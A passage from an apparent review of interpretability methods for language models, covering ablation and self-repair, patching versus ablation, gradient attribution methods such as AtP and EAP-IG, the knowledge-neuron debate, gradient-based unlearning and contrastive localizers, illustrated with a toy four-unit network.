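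One of those models, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, shows how ablation can mislead localization. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the top neuron zeroed, 0.46 with the top two zeroed and 0.000005 with three zeroed. Someone who measured only that question would have strong evidence that the three neurons are necessary for knowing the capital of France. They are necessary for that only because the model needs them to produce any sensible text.

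The search also found the same neurons whichever text it started from, across five languages, which is further evidence that they serve a general function. Qin and colleagues only zeroed or rescaled these neurons, so their experiments don't show whether the models need a signal that varies or a nearly constant one, as in Yavuz's capital questions.

Removing neurons one at a time can also hide how much a model depends on these sets. Llama-3.2-1B has four such neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Perplexity was at most 18.5 after zeroing any one of them, at most 24.9 after zeroing any three, and about 1.6 million after zeroing all four.

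### How much of a group is needed

Yavuz's other experiment began with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

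Yavuz tested this on smaller models with 20 questions he wrote that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question that a model could answer reliably, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This is patching rather than removal, so it tests whether the neurons are sufficient to turn the answer into "Simba". He tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. He counted an answer as flipped when the model scored the first-step answer above the correct one.

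| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions where subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, so the chosen group had a real effect, but no answer needed the whole group. On more than half the questions where the group worked, either of two separate parts would have been enough, as with h1 and h2 in the toy network.

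Some of this reflects the models' confidence rather than their structure. Separate subsets worked on 13 of 15 questions when the original margin was below 4, but on only 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. Many small changes will cross a small margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. The counts cover only the 12 preselected neurons in each case, so the rest of the model may contain further alternatives.

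Unlike the neurons in the capital questions, these were sensitive to activations from other questions. Overwriting them with activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85 to 92% of the margin in the median case. That ties them to the specific question, but it also means that part of the "Simba" effect is disruption, because the model loses "Scar" even when the new values have nothing to do with Simba.

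### Self-repair

In the toy network, h2 does nothing new when h1 is removed. In language models, later components often change their output when an earlier one is missing and partly compensate for it. This self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it was in the intact run. Researchers first saw it in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name. These heads became known as backup name movers.

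Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is what the component's own output adds to the answer's score, with every other component held at its normal value. The *total effect* is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the component and let later components react. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing an output can also disrupt later components.

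In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one. They resampled one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer's score. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention block explained 92% of the variance in the size of this compensation.

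Earlier researchers suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching units off at random. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it.

In response to the ablation, other attention blocks did more and late MLP blocks did less. Those MLP blocks normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an earlier component stops raising it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case in which component P adds x to a score and component N, which depends on P, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating P removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3x. By the usual definition, this counts as 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over P's role. The 0.3x seems the right figure for P's net contribution to the answer's score.

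Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

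Part of the repair comes from plain arithmetic. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the final stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains grows. With S and S′ as the factors before and after ablation,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

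If the original score is 10, a head adds 0.5, and removing the head changes the division factor from S to S′ with S/S′ = 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 (0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31). Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head contributes most. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resampling and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the division factor fixed.

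It is less clear why the rest of the repair happens. One hypothesis is that many heads can do the same job, and whichever comes first does it and signals that it is done. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes only their role in one task. Some basic attention heads, however, do not seem to get repaired at all.

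Later evidence fits the idea that layers routinely adjust to one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean opposite directions). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in these models would therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so its backup heads need another explanation.

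The location of the repair is also uncertain. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that direct-effect measurements become less reliable further from the output, and gives this as the reason every compensating component found so far is in a late layer.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partly underestimating their effects rarely hides them. Borderline components are more likely to end up on the wrong side of a cut-off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find components hidden by self-repair. It ablates a candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and scores how much the candidate's effect grows. In the toy network, where h1 is the main component, zeroing h2 doesn't change the loss at first but raises it by 1.0 once h1 is gone,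 so h2 scores 1. Zeroing h3 raises the loss by 1.0 both times and zeroing h4 never changes it, so both score zero. The test correctly identifies h2 as the backup, but the experimenter must already know that h1 is the main component.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Even without any self-repair, patching and ablation can give opposite verdicts on the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds a separate term to a score:

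s(x) = b(x) + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)

Here x is the prompt, cᵢ(x) is what component i adds, and b(x) is everything else. The sign of s decides between two outputs. Let A be the prompt that supplies activations and B the prompt that receives them. Then:

- patching component i from A into B changes the score by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B);
- ablating component i on B changes the score by −cᵢ(B).

Patching measures the difference between the component's contributions to the two prompts, whereas ablation measures the size of its contribution to one of them. The theorem that neither quantity limits the other follows almost directly from the two subtractions. A component can therefore be sufficient to flip an output when patched without being necessary for that output when ablated.

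Khemais's example of redundancy works with two or more components. With three, each adds −0.5 on prompt B and the rest of the network adds 0.5, for a score of −1. On prompt A, each adds 1 and the rest of the network again adds 0.5, for a score of 3.5.

| Change made on prompt B | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Negative |
| Patch one component from A | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Flips |
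| Ablate one component | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Unchanged |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Flips |

Each of the three components looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. When one is ablated, the other two keep the score below zero, even though nothing in the network compensates for its removal.

The opposite disagreement arises when a component makes the same large contribution to every prompt. Ablation then has a large effect and patching has none. Yavuz's 12 neurons in the capital questions are close to this case. Their effects were almost perfectly additive, as the theorem assumes, and their activations were large and nearly constant. The formulas also show that the disagreement depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation measures the full contribution. Resampling changes the score by the difference between another prompt's contribution and this one's, so it is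 equivalent to patching from a random prompt.

Khemais also found the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values from a list. The prompt gave the lookup key either directly or in a disguised form. Patching the first layer's MLP output between the two forms flipped 85% of the answers, but removing that block's main contribution from its weights left 57% of the answers correct on the affected form. Real transformers satisfy the additive assumption only roughly, because later blocks react to earlier ones. Across 39 ablations in five such networks, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew.

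*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests attention heads with both ablation and patching, because the effect of removing a head may reflect only disruption, while patching a head can change the answer even if other components would have preserved it after an ablation.

### From damage to function

Neuroscientists have inferred function from damage for much longer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that inference on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each lesion, they checked whether the processor could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

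Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when disabled. By the logic of lesion studies, these would be *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to general circuits such as adders, which one game happens to use in a way the others don't. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but classifying transistors by game misdescribes what they do.

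Likewise, if a model loses a fact when certain neurons are removed, that doesn't show that those neurons store the fact. Comparing several behaviours helps, since it would expose the neurons that Qin and colleagues found, but it isn't enough because the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors also pass that test. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor ran a single operation repeatedly, so that a failure could be traced to that operation. For a language model, this means choosing prompts that differ only in the step under study.

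Another approach is to examine what kinds of errors the damage causes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal makes a model speak like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's leaves it fluent but meaningless. The researchers trained a classifier on patients' retellings of *Cinderella* and descriptions of making a sandwich. They added a category for machine gibberish so that general collapse would not count as a specific deficit. They then zeroed heads until the classifier recognized the target disorder, and restored every head that was not needed for the effect.

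The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and disorder, and the other four ended in gibberish. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. This is good evidence that removing particular heads can harm grammar or meaning without making the model's output incoherent. It is weaker evidence that those heads are where the model processes grammar or meaning, because the search continued until it found a set that worked. Many of the same heads also appeared in both the "grammar" and "meaning" lesions.

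## Gradient attribution: estimating importance from slopes

Patching and ablation need a separate run of the model for every component they test. That is practical for a few dozen layers, but Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt. Gradient attribution scores all of them together by measuring how steeply the margin rises or falls as each activation changes, then using that slope to predict what an intervention would do.

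### Scoring every component at once

The simplest version is attribution patching. Suppose a component has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Patching replaces a with a′ and measures the change in the margin m. If the margin followed a straight line between the two values, the change would equal the distance times the slope:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at a

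For an activation with several coordinates, the dot means multiplying each coordinate's change by its slope and adding the results. If a patch would change an activation from (1.0, 2.0) to (0.8, 2.5), the changes are −0.2 and 0.5. With slopes of 0.5 and −0.2, the estimate is (−0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.2.

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, record the activations. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the slope of the margin with respect to every activation.

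In the four-unit network, where m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5, gradient attribution gives all four units a score of 0. On the clean prompt, h1 and h2 sum to 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either doesn't change m, and their slopes are 0. The slope for h4 is also 0. The slope for h3 is 1, but h3 has the same value on both prompts, so its distance is 0.

These estimates are exactly right, since replacing any one unit with its Colosseum value leaves the margin at 0.5. Slopes taken on the corrupted prompt are also exact, giving h1 and h2 a score of 1 each, and restoring either unit raises the margin by 1. The same two units therefore have no effect or a decisive one depending on the direction of the patch, even when the estimates are perfect. Adding the two scores would also overstate their combined effect, because restoring both units raises the margin by 1, not 2.

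### Where the slope misleads

The estimates are also often wrong in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses, and found two common causes of these misses.

The first is saturation, in which the slope is near zero at the clean value but steep elsewhere. If the toy network had no h2 and h1 had a clean value of 2, the slope for h1 would be 0, yet patching h1 to 0 would lower the margin by 1.

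Attention heads saturate easily. A head gives each earlier position a raw score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 with a softmax function. If two positions have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is about 0.00005. If a patch changes the score from 10 to −10, the slope predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.001, but it actually falls to almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

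The second cause is cancellation, which happens when a component raises the answer's score directly while causing later components to lower it. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair produces this kind of near-cancellation, so attribution patching may be least reliable for components that have backups. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the size of the resulting estimates. Their method takes one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when the scores are averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

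They call the method with both corrections AtP\*. In their tests, even the uncorrected version found the most important components with far less computation than patching components singly or in groups. They recommend using the method to make a shortlist and then patching the components on it. Patching exposes any component whose score was overestimated, but not one left off the list because its score was underestimated. To look for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. In the toy network, that check would expose h1 and h2, because any subset containing both lowers the margin by 1.

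Kramár and colleagues tested how well the method ranks components, not how accurate its estimates are. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in its estimates for 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. It was 15 to 22% on the task with two names and 42 to 69% on factual recall. Some of that gap may come from the different corruptions, which swapped names in the first task and inserted random tokens in the second.

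For a single activation, the leading part of the error is

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (a′ − a)²

where curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature created by the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and almost unrelated to it. A repair at the component itself, such as recalculating one softmax, therefore leaves much of the error in place. They instead compute the downstream curvature, which takes one more backward pass, and add the missing term. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error on the task with two names from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

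For factual recall, the same correction only reduced the error from 53.2% to 48.7%. The error also stayed large in smaller models when Zhang and Wang averaged the slope at ten points along each component's own patch. This is odd, because that average approaches the exact effect as the points get closer together. Either ten points are far too few for factual recall, or something besides curvature contributes to the measured error.

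Such errors can change which components appear in a published list. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, because attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Using more prompts doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur in the same direction across prompts. Researchers can therefore measure the error by patching on a few prompts and correct for it on the rest. On factual completion in two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79%, but in one of those models it increased the error on the task with two names by 52%.

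### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It moves the activations in a straight line from a baseline to their clean values and averages the slope along the way:

score of component i = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂m/∂aᵢ over the points b + α(a − b), for α from 0 to 1

Here a stands for the clean activations and b for the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the margin at a and the margin at b.

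With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, h1, h2 and h4 rise together from 0 to 1 while h3 stays at 1. The slope for h1 is 1 until h1 + h2 reaches the cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. The same is true for h2. The two carriers of the fact therefore score 0.5 each, and h3 scores 0 because it doesn't change.

With all zeros as the baseline, h3 also rises from 0. The slope for h1 is now α, the current value of h3, in the first half of the path and again 0 in the second half, so it averages 0.125. The slope for h3 is min(1, 2α), which averages 0.75.

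| Unit | Attribution patching, clean to corrupted | Attribution patching, corrupted to clean | Integrated gradients from the corrupted prompt | Integrated gradients from all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of integrated gradients are exact, and each adds up to 1, but they rank the units differently because their baselines differ. With the corrupted baseline, units get credit for what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, so the carriers of the fact rank first. With the zero baseline, they get credit for everything the network needs to answer at all, so the indispensable constant ranks first. Resample and zero ablation differ in the same way.

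A unit's score also depends on which other units move with it. In the table all the units move together, so h1 and h2 split their joint effect. If only h1 moves, the average slope gives the exact effect of patching h1 alone, which is 0 when h2 is at its clean value and 1 when h2 is at its corrupted value.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to the connections between components, which researchers call edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the slope at the receiving component's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that slope over several blends of the two prompts:

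score of edge u → v = (u′ − u) · average of ∂L/∂v over the blended prompts

where u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, v is the receiver's input, and L is a loss such as the negative of the margin. The blends are mixtures of the two prompts' token vectors, and Hanna and colleagues use five. Five evenly spaced points in the toy network would give h1 and h2 a score of 0.4 instead of 0.5, since the slope is 1 at two of the points and 0 at the other three.

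Blending also lets researchers measure importance by how far a patch shifts all the model's predictions, instead of by a margin. On the clean prompt this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

### When an estimate outperforms the real measurement

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG scores with the results of real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the edges more accurately across the full set. EAP-IG overlapped more with real patching than EAP did only among roughly the top 50 edges.

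They then used each set of scores to build a circuit, a subset of edges meant to reproduce the behaviour by itself. They tested each circuit by replacing the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as EAP's on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, whereas EAP-IG gave a high score to an essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block. Real patching still produced much better circuits on the task with two names. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, but real patching did not.

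*MIB* repeats this kind of comparison across several models and tasks. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's on average, so 0 is the best score. It also includes a small model trained to solve the task with two names using a known circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it, and guessing gives about 0.5. The table covers the cases where *MIB* had enough compute to patch every edge.

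| Method | GPT-2 small, two names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, two names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

In three of the four columns, the estimates did much better than patching, the measurement they approximate. Patching was so slow that it was run on fewer examples, which may partly explain the gap. *MIB* also suggests that the effects of patching edges one at a time do not reliably predict the effect of changing many together.

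The toy network shows how that could happen. Patching single units from the clean prompt gives all four a score of 0, so a circuit built from those scores would be arbitrary. Integrated gradients from the corrupted prompt ranks h1 and h2 first, and either one passes the circuit test alone, because h3 has the same value on the corrupted prompt. The score of 0.5 is a wrong estimate of the single patch's effect, but it is more useful than the correct score of 0 for choosing a set of components.

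*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching, which changes the rules for passing credit backwards through the network, also works well on the benchmark when it replaces integrated gradients. But methods tested on the same benchmark can rank components differently. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by training, and its rankings differed from those of other methods mainly over MLP blocks. This disagreement complicates research on factual recall, where the main claims are about MLP blocks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*.

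### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The most prominent claim that gradients can find stored facts comes from Dai and colleagues, who in 2022 introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for individual MLP neurons that they thought stored particular facts. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its actual value, and kept those that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact.

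*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to earlier work that described MLP blocks as key-value memories, in which a neuron's incoming weights are the key and its outgoing weights are the value. The text patterns that activated neurons in that work were often shallow, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". Dai and colleagues went further, claiming that these memories also hold facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada.

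The paper argues that this is at best an oversimplification. The same kind of editing can also change how a model handles grammar, so a successful edit does not show that the edited neurons hold knowledge about the world. On this view, MLP weights store interpretable patterns that do not amount to knowledge.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Someone could argue that a reliable pattern leading from "the capital of Canada" to "Ottawa" is enough to count as storing the fact. Whether a neuron is specific to that fact is a separate question, which attribution from a zero baseline does not settle. In the toy network, raising one unit at a time from zero gives h3 a score of 1 and the two carriers 0. Checking several wordings would not rule out h3 either, because the network needs it for all of them. A better test is to replace the neuron's activation with its value from a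 question about another country, as Yavuz did with the 12 neurons that turned out to be nearly constant.

### Slopes of weights

Researchers also take gradients with respect to weights, usually to decide which ones to change. A large gradient means that the loss is sensitive to small changes in the weight, but not that the weight holds the relevant information. In the toy network, the slope of the margin with respect to the constant −0.5 is 1, as large as the slope for h3, although the constant holds no information about the Eiffel Tower.

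Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested SalUn, a method that relies on such gradients, in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. SalUn makes a network forget a class of training examples by retraining it with random wrong labels for that class, but it updates only the weights with the largest gradients. In a small image classifier, ResNet-18, they compared updating the half of the weights that SalUn selects, a random half, and all of them, while keeping the rest of the training the same.

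On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, all three versions stopped recognizing the forgotten class. To test whether the network still held information about it, Habbati and colleagues averaged the internal features of five images from the class and used the average to identify others. This worked for 93.2% of images with SalUn's selection, 93.9% with the random selection and 93.6% with no restriction. In a network retrained from scratch without the class, it worked for 41.5%. A random half will include many of the weights that SalUn would choose, so the comparison is less demanding than it sounds. But results on three of the classes were also similar when only 10% of the weights could change.

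The selected weights were barely specific to the class. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared weights divided by the number in either, which would be 0.333 by chance. The overlap was 0.397 between selections for two different classes and 0.395 between a class's selection and one computed from the images the network was supposed to remember. The selection mostly reflected the network's structure, because about 92% of the gradient's squared size was in the later layers before any selection, and the gradient for the remembered images was concentrated there too.

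Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%, so the weights with the largest gradients were not necessary for suppressing the answer. Suppression was slower without them, typically taking two or three passes through the data instead of one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The location of the training also affected how the remaining information was arranged. On CIFAR-100, the five-image test recovered 59.0% of the forgotten images after early-layer training, against 25.5% with SalUn's selection. In both cases, a simple classifier trained on the internal features could still identify the class.

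These experiments involve no language models, whose gradients may be distributed differently. In this classifier, the gradient accurately identified weights where training could quickly suppress the answer. A more precise gradient would have identified the same kind of weights and still not shown where the network stored information about the class.

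## Contrastive selection: choosing components that differ between two sets of prompts

In contrastive selection, an experimenter runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that engages the behaviour and one that doesn't, and keeps the components whose activations differ most between them. This requires no interventions or gradients. Neuroscientists use the same idea in brain imaging, where they call it a functional localizer. To find regions that process faces, for example, they compare people's brain activity when viewing faces with their activity when viewing other objects.

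Contrastive selection takes little enough compute to apply to dozens of behaviours. Because it shows only an association, researchers often ablate the selected components afterwards. This sometimes removes much of the behaviour and sometimes hardly changes it.

### Ranking units by contrast

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a localizer for the human language system to 18 language models. They selected the units (single coordinates of an activation vector) that best separated prompts containing sentences from prompts containing lists of non-words. Ablating these units harmed performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units.

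*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to narrower behaviours: 67 grammatical phenomena, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The procedure has four steps.

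1. Run the model on every sentence and record the residual stream at the last token after each layer.
2. Take the absolute value of each coordinate.
3. For each coordinate, compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with Welch's t-statistic.
4. Keep the 1% of coordinates with the highest scores.

The t-statistic divides the difference in means by its statistical uncertainty:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / n_A + variance of B / n_B)

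where A and B are a unit's values on the two sets and n_A and n_B are the numbers of prompts. Other versions of the method rank components by the plain difference in means, or by the accuracy of a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart from one component's activation.

Step 2 of the procedure misses a coordinate that changes from −3 to 3, because its absolute value is the same in both sets of prompts. Step 4 always returns 1% of the units, even for a behaviour with no compact location.

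The selected units were at least consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for each phenomenon in half and ran the selection on each half, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units. Two random lists would share 1%. Lists from a control in which grammatical sentences received arbitrary labels also shared 1%, so the method was not simply picking units with unusually large or variable activations.

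However, phenomena with more consistent lists were not significantly more affected when Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units. The four-unit network, with its margin m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5, shows how a method can consistently select a unit that doesn't matter. Suppose one set of prompts is about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum. Units h1, h2 and h4 are 1 on the first set and 0 on the second, so contrastive selection would pick all three every time, although h4 has no effect on the output. It would miss h3, which is 1 on both sets, even though the network cannot answer "Paris" without it.

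A t-statistic can even rank the unused unit, h4, first. Suppose each set has 100 prompts, and the activations within each set have a standard deviation of 0.5 for h1 and 0.1 for h4. The means still differ by 1 for both units, but t is about 14 for h1 and 71 for h4. The score measures how reliably a unit's activation distinguishes the two sets, which it can do even if the network doesn't use the unit.

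Ablating the whole selection would not expose the mistake. Setting h1, h2 and h4 to zero lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, which seems to confirm that the method found three important units.

### Differences the experimenter did not intend

Two sets of prompts usually differ in more than one way. Sentences, for example, differ from lists of non-words in grammar, meaning and how familiar the words are. Contrastive selection can pick out a unit that responds to any of these differences.

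Pairs of nearly identical sentences reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether their units for agreement (the matching of verbs to subjects, for example) respond to grammar or to anything odd in a sentence. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar, and ran the selection again. The resulting units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another by 15.3 to 23.2%, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar.

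The units selected for other grammatical phenomena overlapped with those selected for agreement by only 5.7 to 8.2%, less than the units selected for word substitutions did. Some of the selected units therefore probably respond to unexpected words in general.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, controlled the prompts more closely. He looked for neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter code model that respond to Python constructs such as the `for` loop. Comparing code that has loops with code that has none would also pick out neurons that respond to the word "for", so his second set contains the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment or as part of a name. He also measured how much each neuron's activation varies on ordinary code and expressed its response in those units, so that neurons with naturally large activations would not dominate the ranking.

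Even so, the surrounding code differed. Wilam had planned to match how often other constructs appeared nearby, so that the share of prompts containing any one of them differed by at most 0.15. Across the eight compound statements he checked, the largest difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. He could correct the mismatch afterwards for two of them, `for` and `with`, by giving some prompts more weight. The list of neurons for `for` barely changed, but the old and new lists for `with` shared only 77% of their neurons, compared with 92 to 94% for lists from two independent draws of prompts. So the mismatch had put a noticeable number of neurons on the `with` list.

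### Removing the selected units

For grammar, ablation has mostly supported the selection. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units for a phenomenon, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. They mainly tested each set of units on its own phenomenon, so the result doesn't show how much the units matter for other tasks. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a clearer contrast for parts of speech in Llama-3. Ablating the selected neurons changed the model's label for 22% of nouns and 59% of adjectives, while ablating random neurons changed it for less than 5% of either.

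Localizers for reasoning have done worse. The project page for AlKhamissi and colleagues' paper reports that removing units selected for demanding mental work or for reasoning about other minds affected performance on the relevant benchmarks in some models but not in others. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested these two localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

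One study looked for units involved in reasoning about minds by comparing ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matches reality. It looked for mathematics units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. It then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation and, as controls, the 1% with the lowest or a random 1%. Zeroing the top units was not significantly more harmful than the controls on any benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units did more damage than zeroing the top ones.

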